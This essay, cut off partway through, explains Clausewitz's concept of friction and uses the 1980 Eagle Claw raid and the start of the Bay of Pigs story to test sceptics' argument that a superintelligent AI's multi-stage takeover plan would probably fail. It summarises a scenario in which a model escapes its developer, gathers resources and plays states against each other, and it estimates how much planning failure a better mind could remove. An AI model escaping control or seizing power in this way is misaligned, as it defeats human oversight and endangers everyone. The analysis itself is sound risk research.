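# Clausewitzian friction and how often complex military and covert operations fail

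## What friction is, and the argument built on it

In military theory, friction means everything that makes real action fall short of the plan, including breakdowns, weather, delay, fatigue, misunderstanding, chance and the enemy's response. Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who served in the wars against Napoleon, gave the word this sense. Watts (2004), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, traces it to a letter that Clausewitz sent his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before the French defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. The Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and Clausewitz complained that "constant friction with the opinions of others" paralysed his gifted teacher, Gerhard von Scharnhorst. Over the next two decades he broadened the concept from quarrels at headquarters to everything that separates war on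 paper from real war. The idea runs through *On War*, the unfinished book that his widow published.

Some researchers fear that an AI system much more capable than any human could plan and carry out a seizure of power. Sceptics have lately borrowed the idea of friction from military studies to argue that a long plan with many moving parts would probably fail, even if a superior mind had drawn it up. They cite well-resourced operations that collapsed, such as Eagle Claw, the American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980, and the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. Their argument depends partly on how often complex plans fail and how much of that failure a better planner could prevent.

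### Clausewitz's account

Clausewitz writes in *On War* (Book I, chapter 7) that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey by evening, four or five leagues on a good road with post-horses. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. Then come hills, poor roads and a dark night, and he is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodgings. None of these setbacks is a disaster, and no enemy causes them. *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction* (Garard, 2023) retells the story with a modern flight, in which the plane arrives late, the gate changes, a repair takes time, and by then the crew has run out of legal working hours.

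Clausewitz argues that an army looks like a machine but consists of individuals, and the least important of them can cause a delay. Friction acts throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a real machine, so chance can interfere anywhere. Fog can stop a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, so that a battalion arrives too late. He compares action in war to movement in a "resistant medium" such as water, where a man immersed to his neck cannot even walk well. He therefore likens the sound theorist to a swimming master who teaches strokes on dry land, and whose lessons look ludicrous to anyone who forgets the water. In his view, theorists who have never been in the water themselves teach only how to walk, which everyone already knows.

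Few of Clausewitz's remedies for friction amount to thinking harder. A strong will pushes through obstacles, but it also wears down the army. Experience gives an officer a feel for what will and will not work, which he says nobody can learn from theory. In the chapter after the one on friction, he names only one lubricant that reduces it, an army's familiarity with war. The experienced soldier is like someone whose eyes have adjusted to a dark room. Peacetime exercises are a weak substitute, but he still recommends them because a soldier who has met a difficulty even once is half acquainted with it. Garard adds method, the drilled routines that let people act together without working everything out afresh.

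The quality of the commander's mind still matters. Clausewitz ends the chapter by saying that a great general needs "many other rare qualities of the mind" besides will and experience. He also wants the general to know friction so as to overcome it "where that is possible", and not to expect a precision that friction rules out. The AI argument depends on this distinction between reducible and irreducible friction. Reducible friction is failure that better reasoning, or better use of obtainable information, would have prevented, while irreducible friction is failure that even the ablest planner could not have foreseen or prevented with the means at hand.

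### Fog, error and bad goals

Clausewitz treats the fog of war, meaning uncertainty about one's own side, the enemy and the surroundings, as one source of friction, though American officers often speak of "fog and friction" as if they were separate. In his chapter on information, he writes that many reports in war contradict each other, more are false, and most are doubtful, and that fear multiplies the false ones. He counts the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction. Kiesling (2001), in *On War Without the Fog*, rejects the habit of calling mental difficulties fog and physical ones friction. She reads friction as covering both the physical difficulty of moving and fighting armies and the fear, hardship and bad information that hamper a commander.

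The word "intelligence" in that chapter can mislead English readers. The standard modern translation, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, uses it for the chapter's subject, which J. J. Graham's old translation calls "information". It means information gathered about an enemy or a place, whereas writers on "superintelligence" mean cognitive ability, or how well an agent reasons, plans and learns. It is easy to have one without the other, since a brilliant analyst may have no sources and a mediocre staff may have a good spy. People writing loosely in this area often confuse the two meanings, as if a better mind automatically had better reports. A better mind may make better use of the reports it has and may think of easier ways to get new ones, but it still has to get them.

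Plain error is a mistake that someone could have found in the plan before the operation began, such as a fuel calculation that does not add up. People confuse error with friction because the two usually occur together. An engine failure on the way to the target is friction. If the planners knew how often such engines fail and took no spare, that is error, and the mission's failure counts as reducible. A bad goal is a separate problem, because an operation can go exactly to plan and still achieve nothing worthwhile. Watts counts mismatches between ends and means as friction, and gives the American war in Vietnam as his example. For judging a planner, it is clearer to separate bad goals from friction, since a foolish aim, unlike a breakdown, is entirely the fault of whoever chose it.

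### Five sources of friction

Clausewitz never settled on one list of the causes of friction. An essay he wrote for the Prussian crown prince in 1812 gives eight, several of them overlapping, and the first book of *On War* gives four. Watts, who holds that friction is built into combat and that technology will not remove it, finds eight in *On War* as a whole. Excluding bad goals and grouping the other causes by what a planner could do about them leaves five groups.

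1. Missing information. The fact exists, but the planner does not have it. This is the fog of war, and much of it is reducible at a price, because scouting takes time and can give the plan away. Operational security makes the shortage worse on purpose: it keeps an operation secret, including from most of the people who carry it out.
2. Unpredictable events. Here no fact was available to collect. Nobody can forecast the weather of a particular day a month ahead, however good the instruments. A planner can leave room for a storm but cannot know that it will come.
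3. Physical breakdown. Horses go lame, engines fail, guns stick in heavy ground, supplies run out. One failure is hard to predict, but the rate often is not, so spares and maintenance deal with a good part of it.
4. Human and organisational limits. Clausewitz thought danger and bodily exertion perhaps the greatest causes of friction, since frightened and exhausted people think badly. Misread orders, rivalry between commanders, political restrictions on the use of force and subordinates who report what their superiors wish to hear also belong here.
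5. The opponent's reaction. The other side has a will of its own and changes its behaviour in response to the plan.

Writers disagree about the last of these. Garard reads friction as a condition of one's own action, which the enemy affects only indirectly by making the surroundings more dangerous and confusing. The American fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd, whose pencilled notes on Clausewitz she quotes, complained that *On War* is too inward-looking and has nothing on increasing the enemy's friction. Watts finds the interaction with the enemy in Book II and counts it as a source of friction. An explanation of why operations fail has to include it, because a great many have failed when the plan depended on defenders being asleep and they were awake.

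### The argument, premise by premise

Adam Elkus (2023), in *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, an essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, applies Clausewitz by name to stories of AI takeover. In those stories, he complains, only the human beings ever meet friction. The machine has no body and depends on other people for every physical act, and yet its persuasion, bribery and blackmail always work. Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

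1. An agent that seeks decisive power on the strength of several narrow advantages needs a plan with many stages, each of which depends on earlier ones.
2. Operations of that kind often fail.
3. Greater cognitive ability leaves much of the cause of failure untouched.
4. So such a plan would probably fail, even with a far abler planner.

A narrow advantage is superiority in some fields, such as hacking or persuasion, but not in all. The first premise does not cover an AI system with one overwhelming weapon, and it may not cover one that people hand power to bit by bit, but it fits most of the published stories. Elkus retells one from the web forum LessWrong in which a language model learns to hack for profit, escapes its developer's control, gathers resources abroad, wins the cooperation of China and Iran, sets Western states against each other, and finally exploits quarrels within the Chinese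 leadership to get more computing power. *Contra EY*, an essay answering the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, criticizes another story, which ends with self-replicating bacteria, because the AI would have to get every step of an untried technology right without trial and error. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that an AI has reason to attempt a takeover only if it cares about consequences far enough ahead for the plan to succeed and the power to be useful. The evidence on the first premise comes from tests of AI systems on long tasks and from attempts to estimate how complex such a plan would have to be.

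The evidence for the second premise is historical. It includes the investigated failures of Eagle Claw and the Bay of Pigs, complicated operations that succeeded, which are evidence against the premise, and counts of coups, assassinations, covert regime changes and raids, which provide base rates. A base rate is the share of past attempts of a given kind that succeeded. It depends heavily on the reference class, the set of cases chosen as comparable, and there are no past cases of a superhuman planner to include.

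The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Elkus's main case is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which an isolated planner relied on informants, spies and senior officers who each had a reason to pass pleasing news upwards. The case illustrates the fourth source of friction well, but it is weaker support for the premise. By Elkus's own account, bad military planning and wildly wrong beliefs about Ukrainian resistance did much of the damage, along with bad luck. An abler planner might have discounted flattering reports and so avoided a large part of the failure. Elkus's point about people gaming machines is harder to answer. Uber and Lyft drivers, for instance, have colluded to trigger price surges in the software that manages them. People who know that a system is steering them change their behaviour, and the system has to start again. Elkus grants that his objections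 do not "decisively refute" the takeover scenarios.

Physics provides a firmer basis for irreducible friction. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, point to chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially until prediction becomes useless. Weather simulations do worse than historical averages after about ten days, and no amount of cognitive ability removes the measurement error they start from. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in the same way, though they call the question partly unsolved. The best reply, from a reader commenting on their post, is that a good planner would not try to predict the unpredictable and would choose plans that do not depend on it. People already do this with the weather by building roofs. Chaos therefore limits forecasting more strictly than it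 limits getting what one wants, and how much it hinders a planner depends on whether robust plans are available.

Others expect ability to count for much more. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, argues that a superintelligence would in theory suffer almost no friction, since it would adjust to events at once. He accepts that nonlinear dynamics make perfect knowledge impossible, but still expects the machine's friction to be negligible next to a human commander's. This is speculation about a machine that does not exist, and he says little about subordinates, supply or an equally quick opponent. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, suggests that such systems might find courses of action too complex for humans to plan in reasonable time. On Clausewitz's terms, it is doubtful that such complexity would help, because each added part is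 one more thing that can go wrong. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the US Naval War College Review, concludes that new sensors, networks and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others and perhaps creating new ones. Three kinds of evidence bear on the third premise: theories of why friction persists, military trials of better information, and tests of AI systems that have to act on hidden information.

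### Compounding

The link between many stages and probable failure is arithmetic. Suppose a plan has *n* stages, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then

$P = p^n$

If an operation has twenty independent stages that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the whole operation succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per stage, it succeeds 82% of the time. This compounding catches people out because 95% feels nearly certain, yet twenty stages that each fail one time in twenty produce an average of one failure per attempt.

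Stages are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probability of success at another. Real plans break this assumption, which can make an estimate too low or too high. If the same thing decides several stages, such as whether the planner has understood the opponent, early success is evidence that later stages will succeed too, and multiplying the separate figures gives too low an answer. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a blog post about forecasts of this type, makes this point and adds that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Alternatives help less than they seem to, however, when one event can remove all of them, which engineers call common-cause failure. Two routes that are each open 80% of the time give a 96% chance of getting through if they close independently, but only 80% if the same storm closes both.

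A second try changes the calculation even more. If the planner can notice each failure and repeat the stage once at the same odds, a stage's chance of success rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance that all twenty stages succeed rises to 95%. Secret operations on a fixed timetable seldom allow a second try, because a failed stage tends to alert the opponent or use up the available time. A patient planner whose failures go unnoticed by the opponent might often get one.

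The formula also shows what the third premise has to establish. Take twenty independent stages that each fail 5% of the time under a human planner, and suppose an abler one removes a share *r* of those failures:

$P = (1 - 0.05(1 - r))^{20}$

If only a fifth of the friction is reducible, the plan's chance of success rises from 36% to 44%, and it still probably fails. The chance is 60% if half is reducible and 82% if four fifths is. In the last case, the sceptic's conclusion no longer holds, even though a fifth of the friction remains.

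## Operation Eagle Claw: the 1980 rescue attempt in Iran

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Diplomacy and sanctions failed to free them, and in April 1980, with 53 people still captive, President Jimmy Carter approved a rescue, Operation Eagle Claw. It ended on its first night at a desert refuelling site about 200 miles from Tehran, where eight Americans died in an accident. Iranian forces played no part, because the mission stayed secret until the rescuers had left Iran. Nearly everything that went wrong came from the weather and from the Americans' own machines, organisation and fear of discovery.

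The best account of why the mission failed is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report. Six generals and admirals wrote it, three retired and three still serving, under Admiral James L. Holloway III, a former head of the US Navy. None of them had worked on the operation, and one had commanded the 1970 raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam. They saw every document and interviewed everyone they asked for. But they reported to the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, who had approved the plan, and their instructions were to recommend improvements, so their praise of individuals needs some discounting. Their technical findings are easier to trust because they are often awkward for the planners.

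### The plan

Russell, in *Crisis in Iran*, a chapter of US Air Force history, gives the plan in most detail. It covered two nights:

1. Eight RH-53D helicopters, a Navy minesweeping type, leave the aircraft carrier Nimitz and fly nearly 600 nautical miles, low and in darkness, to a stretch of desert with the code name Desert One. Six C-130 transport planes bring the assault force and the fuel there from Masirah, an island off Oman.
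2. At Desert One the helicopters refuel and take the assault force aboard. The mission stopped here.
3. Before dawn the helicopters drop the men in the hills south-east of Tehran and fly on to a hiding place of their own, 15 miles further north.
4. Two agents already in Iran lead the men five miles on foot to a dry valley, where they wait out the day.
5. On the second night the agents help to fetch six trucks from a warehouse in Tehran, and the force drives into the city.
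6. The main body climbs the embassy wall, overpowers the guards and finds the hostages, while 13 men free three more at the Foreign Ministry.
7. The helicopters collect everyone from the embassy grounds or, if obstacles prevent a landing, from a nearby football stadium.
8. Meanwhile Army Rangers seize an airfield at Manzariyeh, about 35 miles south of the city, and hold it.
9. Jet transports fly everyone out of Iran. The Rangers destroy whatever equipment remains and leave.

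According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One* (1999), the plan also called for three gunships to circle over Tehran, and 44 aircraft were waiting at six widely separated places when the operation began. All four armed services took part.

The planners knew the helicopters were the plan's main weakness. They required at least eight aboard the carrier, seven to launch, six fit to leave Desert One and five at the hiding place. The minimum of six was based on weight. The War Zone's *How The Iran Hostage Rescue Was Supposed To Go Down* puts the assault force at 120 men, each weighing 270 pounds with equipment. That works out at 5,400 pounds per helicopter with six helicopters and nearly 6,500 with five.

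Early planning assumed about 80 men and four helicopters. But the United States had almost no sources left in Tehran, so Colonel Charles Beckwith, who commanded the Army's new counter-terrorist unit, Delta Force, had to prepare to search as many as six buildings. That took more men. The number of helicopters rose to six, then seven, then eight, both to carry the extra men and because summer was coming and helicopters lift less in hot air. The lack of intelligence had thus made the mission more dependent on machinery.

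### Three lost helicopters

All eight helicopters took off in working order soon after 7:30 p.m. Iranian time on 24 April. About two hours later, a cockpit light warned the crew of Helicopter 6 that a rotor blade might be failing. The spar of an RH-53D blade, its hollow main beam, holds pressurized nitrogen, and a loss of pressure can mean a crack, a leaky valve or a bad seal. The crew landed, found that the gauge on the blade confirmed the warning, and abandoned the aircraft, as normal procedure required. Another helicopter picked them up.

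The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers found that by the end of 1979 RH-53Ds had flown 38,216 hours without a cracked spar. The Navy had sent back 210 blades for inspection or repair, 43 of them because of this warning, and all 210 were sound. Sikorsky, the manufacturer, had calculated in 1974 that after a crack began, a blade would last about 79 hours at 100 knots, 27 hours at 120 knots, and less than two and a half hours at 170 knots. The helicopters were flying at about 120 knots that night, and Helicopter 6 had perhaps six hours left to fly to its hiding place.

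Its crew did not know any of this. Most of the pilots were Marines, who flew other models of the same helicopter, and cracked spars had caused three crashes in the wider family. Nobody could have predicted that one blade would lose pressure that night, but losing the helicopter over it was reducible friction. The Navy and the manufacturer had records of the facts that might have kept it flying, and the planners had a reason to look for them because the warning had also come up in training.

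An hour after that landing, the remaining helicopters flew into a cloud of suspended dust, then a second, thicker one. The pilots were flying at about 200 feet, steering mainly by sight through night-vision goggles, and they lost sight of the ground and each other. In the second cloud, an electrical fault disabled several instruments that Helicopter 5's pilots needed to fly blind. Four hours into the flight, its commander turned back toward the carrier. He was about 25 minutes from clear air and 55 minutes from Desert One.

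The pilot who turned back told the reviewers that he would probably have gone on if he had known that the dust ended and the destination was clear. The reviewers believed him, though he had reason to defend his decision. At Desert One, his crew could also have taken replacement equipment from a helicopter that was going no further. Colonel James Kyle, the Air Force officer in command at Desert One, argues in a later book, quoted by The War Zone, that the pilot lost his nerve. The crew broke radio silence to tell the carrier they were coming back, and Kyle asks why they did not break it to find out about the weather. Other crews, who knew no more than they did, kept going and arrived.

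The electrical fault was bad luck, but the decision to turn back was avoidable. By the helicopter commander's own account, one message about the weather at Desert One would have been enough for him to continue, and the crew of the leading C-130 already knew the conditions there.

Helicopter 2 reached the desert site with a hydraulic pump that had failed after fluid leaked through a cracked nut. The crew had flown on hoping for a repair, but there was no spare pump. The reviewers thought it reasonable not to have brought one, since such a failure usually spreads metal fragments through the hydraulic system, and the crew would have had to change filters and flush the whole system before daylight. The pilot was willing to continue on the one remaining hydraulic system. Lieutenant Colonel Edward Seiffert, who led the helicopters, overruled him because at that weight and temperature the controls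 might lock, killing everyone aboard.

Kyle tried to change Seiffert's mind, and still believed years later that the force had never had fewer than seven flyable helicopters that night. Seiffert's caution seems better founded. According to The War Zone, the other aircraft could not have taken on the passengers of a helicopter that went down on the way, and no search party could have set out for at least 30 hours. Of the three losses, this one comes closest to irreducible friction. Nobody could have known in advance that that particular nut would fail, and the only real protection against such failures was more helicopters.

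With five helicopters left, Beckwith refused to leave some of his men behind and continue. When Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later asked him what would have happened if he had continued, he answered, "It would have been a disaster." Kyle passed the recommendation to abort up the chain of command, and Carter accepted it.

The deaths came afterwards, when a helicopter had to move so that another could refuel for the return flight. Its rotors raised a thick cloud of sand, and the pilot's only point of reference was an air controller standing in front of him. When the controller backed away from the blast, the pilot thought his own aircraft was drifting backwards, corrected forward, and flew into a C-130 carrying fuel and men. Both aircraft burned, and the survivors left in the remaining C-130s.

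The reviewers list no cause for the collision beyond the conditions, so how far it was avoidable is a matter of judgement. Blowing sand and darkness came with the site, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, nobody had rehearsed a withdrawal from Desert One. Rehearsal is the standard way to prevent this kind of accident, so at least some of the risk could have been reduced.

### Eight launched, six needed

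How likely was it that enough helicopters would arrive? If each of *n* helicopters has the same chance *p* of reaching Desert One fit to continue, and each one's fate is independent of the others', the chance of having at least six is

$P = \sum_{k=6}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$

This differs from the compounding of stages, where every part must work, because the planners could afford to lose two. The answer depends very much on *p*:

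| Helicopters launched | 90% reliable | 80% reliable | 62.5% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96% | 80% | 37% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 97% | 69% |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 88% |

The last column uses the rate observed on the night, five out of eight (62.5%). At 90% reliability, eight helicopters seem like enough. At 80%, the mission ends at Desert One one time in five, and at 62.5% it ends there more often than not. A modest overestimate of the helicopters' reliability can therefore make a risky plan look safe.

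The helicopters' true reliability is uncertain. Five out of eight is a single night's sample, and even with 80% reliability, five or fewer would still be working one time in five. The 62.5% also counts as breakdowns two helicopters that might have flown on if their crews had known more. But the planners were too optimistic. They had relied on 18 months of statistics for the whole RH-53D fleet, which seemed to show that eight helicopters were enough. In an annex to the Top Secret version of their report, since declassified, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers concluded that the planners, and the Joint Chiefs themselves, "were led to believe the risks of mechanical failure were lower than actual".

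The reviewers estimated that a planner free of other constraints would have asked for at least 10 helicopters under the task force's combat rules, 11 in the most likely case, and up to 12 on peacetime records. If each helicopter is 80% reliable, ten is the smallest number that gives at least a 95% chance of having six that work. According to The War Zone, the task force's after-action report found that the planners would have sent at least ten if they had thought three failures in so short a time even remotely possible.

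Beckwith had asked for ten helicopters, but the Navy replied that the Nimitz's hangar deck would hold no more than eight. Russell repeats this and adds that Soviet satellites would have spotted any helicopters on the open deck. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers disagreed about the limit. They found that the Nimitz could have carried a few more with little or no effect on her other work, that crews were available, and that the fuel at Desert One would have been enough for at least ten if the planners had accepted a smaller reserve. Apart from secrecy, they saw nothing to prevent a launch of 11. Their judgment should probably carry more weight here because their chairman was a naval aviator who had commanded an aircraft carrier in combat.

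Planners could have mostly avoided the shortage of helicopters by better estimating how many the mission needed and accepting the added risk to secrecy of sending that many.

### Dust as a common cause

The table is based on the assumption that helicopters fail independently, which did not hold in the dust. Spare helicopters protect much less well against a common-cause failure than against separate breakdowns, because the spares fly through the same dust cloud.

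An example with invented numbers shows how much it can matter that helicopters fail together. Suppose that three nights in four are clear and each helicopter is then 95% reliable, while on the fourth night dust reduces reliability to 50%. The average is about 84%. A planner who uses that average and treats failures as independent calculates an 87% chance that at least six of eight helicopters arrive, and a 99.9% chance that at least six of twelve do. The real chances are 78% and 90%, because failures are concentrated on dusty nights. Eight helicopters are almost certain to be enough on clear nights, but on dusty nights even twelve are enough only 61% of the time.

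In the actual operation, the dust contributed to only one of the three helicopter losses. Helicopter 6 was already on the ground when the dust began, and Helicopter 2 was lost because of a cracked nut. Helicopter 5 turned back because of an electrical fault that would have been only a nuisance without the dust. The dust also broke up the formation, so nobody knew who was still flying, and Seiffert himself turned round and landed for a time. The six helicopters that got through arrived separately, 50 to 85 minutes late, while the C-130s used up fuel waiting on the ground with their engines running.

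The mission was short of time as well as helicopters. The helicopters' part of the first night needed eight hours of darkness, and the planners had allowed one hour to spare. An 85-minute delay used up that margin. The reviewers thought the delay alone could have justified an abort, and that six sound helicopters leaving so late might have ended in "a more serious situation". Ten or twelve helicopters would have been just as late. The task force had also decided in advance that the whole flight would turn back if it met weather the pilots could not safely fly through by sight, and in that case extra helicopters would have made no difference.

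A miscalculation may explain some of the delay. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kyle learned months later that someone had miscalculated the helicopters' flight time by 55 minutes. The official reviewers blame the dust and don't mention this mistake. If Kyle is right, the first helicopters arrived roughly when a correct timetable would have had them arrive, and much of the delay was due to human error, the easiest kind of failure to reduce.

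Two weeks after the failure, the Department of Defense argued in *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* (1980) that it could not have reduced the friction caused by the dust. The weather team had practised for months by forecasting conditions on the Iranian routes every day and checking the results. On the day, the forecast was right except for the dust, which the department described as very local and beyond the state of the art to predict. The department's claim about forecasting is probably fair, because few weather stations reported from that desert and satellite pictures were of limited use at night.

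Forecasting was only one way to deal with dust, however. The weather annex of the plan included the weather team's table of how often suspended dust occurred, by place and month, taken from a survey that the task force had had since December. The pilots never heard of the table. They told the reviewers that the dust surprised them and that nobody had advised them of it. If they and their commanders had taken the table seriously, a C-130 could have flown the route ahead of them to check for dust. C-130s could also have guided the helicopters, since they had navigators and infrared sensors, which the helicopters lacked, and could fly slowly enough to stay with them. The reviewers thought that guides would most likely have got Helicopter 5 to Desert One and allowed the mission to proceed. The mission could also have been postponed by several days.

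Planners therefore could not have predicted the dust on 24 April, but they could have reduced the surprise it caused. This fits the reply to Heninger and Johnson's argument from chaos: a planner who cannot predict the weather can still choose a plan that copes with it. The precautions would have required few extra aircraft and little extra fuel, but they would have increased the chance of discovery.

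### What secrecy cost

The rescue depended on surprise, because if the guards had known that anyone was coming, they could have moved or killed the hostages. The reviewers wrote that success was "totally dependent upon maintaining secrecy". Operational security therefore influenced every decision, and many of the failures can be traced to it.

Secrecy prevented a full rehearsal. The helicopter crews trained in Arizona, Delta Force mostly in North Carolina, and the Air Force crews in Florida and on Guam. They came together for exercises, but the C-130 and helicopter crews often did not meet beforehand, or afterwards to discuss what had gone wrong. The Department of Defense said there had been four full-scale rehearsals with all elements of the force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers said the whole force never rehearsed the final plan together. Their version is more likely, because they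 had interviewed the participants and had no operation to defend. The only trial of Desert One took place ten days before the mission, with two C-130s and four helicopters.

At Desert One, the noise of 28 engines made speech and radio hard to follow, and the dust made it hard to see who was who. The commander there had no marked command post and no runners. When he left his radio to talk to others, his operator sent an incomplete message about the collision, and several bases called to ask what had happened. Some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders and questioned the instruction to leave their aircraft. The reviewers thought that a dress rehearsal would have exposed many of these problems. They did not think that better organisation at Desert One would have changed the outcome, because the helicopters were already lost by then.

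Radio silence did more direct harm. The helicopters were to signal each other with lights, and silence on the radio meant that all was well. In the dust the lights were useless, and silence no longer showed that all was well. When Seiffert landed in the first cloud, he could not tell whether the others had flown on, turned back or lost him. He reached headquarters on a special radio and was told to continue, but the other helicopters could not hear the exchange. The carrier could have broadcast the weather at Desert One and the number of helicopters still flying over a secure channel. The reviewers thought this was unlikely to have given anything away.

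The leading C-130, with Kyle aboard, had flown through the same dust ahead of the helicopters, accidentally providing the weather reconnaissance that planners had rejected as too risky. The first cloud was thin at 2,000 feet, and Kyle considered sending a warning but decided that it did not matter. When he met the thicker cloud he tried to warn Seiffert, but the message never got through.

Pilots normally question weather forecasters directly, but the task force also kept the two groups apart to protect the secret. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites, so the forecasters never heard the pilots' concerns and the pilots had nobody to ask about dust. Meanwhile, an unchecked report about Iranian radar reached the helicopter crews directly, although analysts had concluded otherwise. The reviewers suspected that the report affected how high some pilots chose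 to fly, and they listed uncertainty about radar among the reasons Helicopter 5 turned back.

Secrecy also weakened the scrutiny of the plan. The task force considered having a small group of experienced outsiders criticise the plan as it developed, but decided against it to limit the number of people involved, so the planners reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs relied on oral briefings without their usual staff, and as far as the reviewers could find out, nobody ever issued a complete written plan. An independent critic might well have asked for evidence that eight helicopters were enough.

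Secrecy also kept the force from acting on a late report that might have helped it. On 23 April, the day before the launch, the force received word that all the hostages were in one embassy building, the chancery. If the report was correct, Beckwith no longer needed to search six buildings and could have taken fewer men, perhaps few enough for five helicopters. Nobody told him where the report came from, so he did not trust it and kept his force as it was. Air & Space Forces Magazine says this decision may have been critical.

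The Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewers believed that most of their suggested changes could have been made safely under a more precise security plan, one that chose carefully whom to tell instead of telling as few people as possible. But they called this their most difficult judgement and admitted that nobody could say at what point looser rules would have let the secret out. Under the rules they criticised, 44 aircraft and several thousand men had got into position without being discovered. In the classified annex, the reviewers described the danger from extra helicopters as conjecture that nobody could quantify.

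Planners could still have reduced some of this friction. Telling the pilots about the dust table would have added almost no risk to secrecy, since they already knew about the mission. A full rehearsal in the western desert, a reconnaissance flight or four more helicopters on the carrier would each have given observers something more that they might notice. A planner with better judgement could have balanced secrecy and preparation better, but could not have avoided the trade-off. Anyone who needs both surprise and the cooperation of many people has to keep some of them uninformed, and they will make mistakes that the missing information would have prevented.

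### The reviewers' verdict

Holloway's group reached its conclusions unanimously. They found the idea of a small clandestine rescue sound, the plan feasible and probably the best available, and the decision to go ahead justified. They called the mission high-risk, with "little margin to compensate for mistakes or plain bad luck". An unexpected rate of helicopter failure and poor visibility on the way to Desert One directly caused the abort. Behind these they saw the more general weaknesses of excessive secrecy and improvised organisation. No standing force for such a task existed in November 1979, so the Joint Chiefs had to find a commander, a staff, units and a plan all at once.

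The reviewers also insisted that no single action or omission had caused the failure, and that their alternatives, even combined, could not have guaranteed success. That is true, but their own findings suggest that the alternatives would have greatly improved the odds, at least for the first night. Without the dust, Helicopter 5 would have arrived, and with one more helicopter still in service, six would have reached Desert One despite the dust. Launching ten or eleven helicopters, using C-130s as guides, or sending one radio message to Helicopter 5 would each probably have got the force past the point where it stopped.

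Eagle Claw therefore supports the AI sceptics' third premise, that greater cognitive ability leaves much of the cause of failure untouched, less strongly than its reputation suggests. Most of what stopped the mission was reducible, and much of it could have been reduced by using facts that somebody on the American side already had. But the reviewers' main recommendations were a permanent counter-terrorist task force and a standing panel of experienced officers to criticise secret plans. The military did eventually create a joint Special Operations Command. The reviewers expected more from people who had worked together for years than from a cleverer plan, and much of Clausewitz's advice on friction was of the same kind.

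A single failure cannot show how often rescues fail, and a rescue in Iran in April 2026 succeeded. It also cannot show how this mission would have gone after Desert One, with seven of the nine stages still to come. Secrecy was already at some risk. Desert One lay beside a road, and in the first minutes the Americans had stopped a bus with 44 people aboard and set fire to a fuel truck, whose driver escaped in a pickup. The planners had expected traffic and meant to fly the bus passengers out of the country temporarily. But the force would still have left a burnt truck, an empty bus and at least one broken helicopter near a well-used road, and would then have had to hide for a whole day before the assault.

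The reviewers believed that the rest of the plan was sound and that the overall chance of success had been good, but they gave no number. They wrote that once Iranian forces began to react, any study of the probabilities would have been "essentially a matter of conjecture".

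## The Bay of Pigs: the 1961 landing in Cuba

On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles of Brigade 2506 landed on the south coast of Cuba to begin the overthrow of Fidel Castro. The CIA had recruited, trained and armed them. They ran out of ammunition and surrendered two days later. The Eagle Claw force never met an enemy, but Brigade 2506 did, so the enemy's reaction contributed to its defeat. Two official inquiries, a formal rebuttal and a long CIA history later reached different conclusions about whether politicians ruined a sound plan or the plan could never have worked.

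### From infiltration to invasion

The CIA's original plan was much smaller than the landing. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the agency's inspector general, describes it in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961). President Dwight Eisenhower approved the programme in March 1960, with a budget of $4.4 million. Exiles would slip into Cuba to organise and lead resistance groups. By June the planners wanted 500 men in about 25 teams, though they admitted to the National Security Council that resistance groups had not yet emerged in strength. In August they told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that any large operation was "dependent upon widespread guerrilla resistance".

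That resistance did not grow. The first air drop, in September, ended with the capture and execution of a valued agent. The project had only one boat regularly available, winter weather made landings almost impossible, and Castro's army was receiving tens of thousands of tons of Soviet-bloc arms. On 4 November 1960 the CIA's Cuba branch switched to a conventional landing force. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations, had concluded that Cuba had no organised underground to supply, according to *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a teaching case from Harvard's Kennedy School. The planners had first intended a landing to support a rebellion, but now they needed it to start one.

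In the CIA's *Trinidad (Concept of Operation)* (1961), the force was to seize and defend an area around Trinidad, a town on the south coast. The plan had five main stages:

1. Exile bombers destroy Castro's small air force on the ground.
2. The force lands by sea and parachute, and unloads its supplies.
3. It holds a beachhead against the Cuban army.
4. Exile political leaders arrive, while the bombers hold off the army and make Castro look powerless.
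5. Over the following weeks the population rises, the army turns on Castro, or outside forces join in.

If the beachhead fell, the men would go into the hills as guerrillas or leave by sea.

In March 1961 President John F. Kennedy, who had inherited the project, rejected Trinidad as too conspicuous for an operation the United States meant to deny. The planners moved the landing west to the Zapata swamps around the Bay of Pigs. The Brigade would have held a perimeter of about 11 miles, anchored on hills, at Trinidad. It had to hold a beachhead 40 miles wide at Zapata, according to *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (Warner, 1998), an article by a CIA staff historian.

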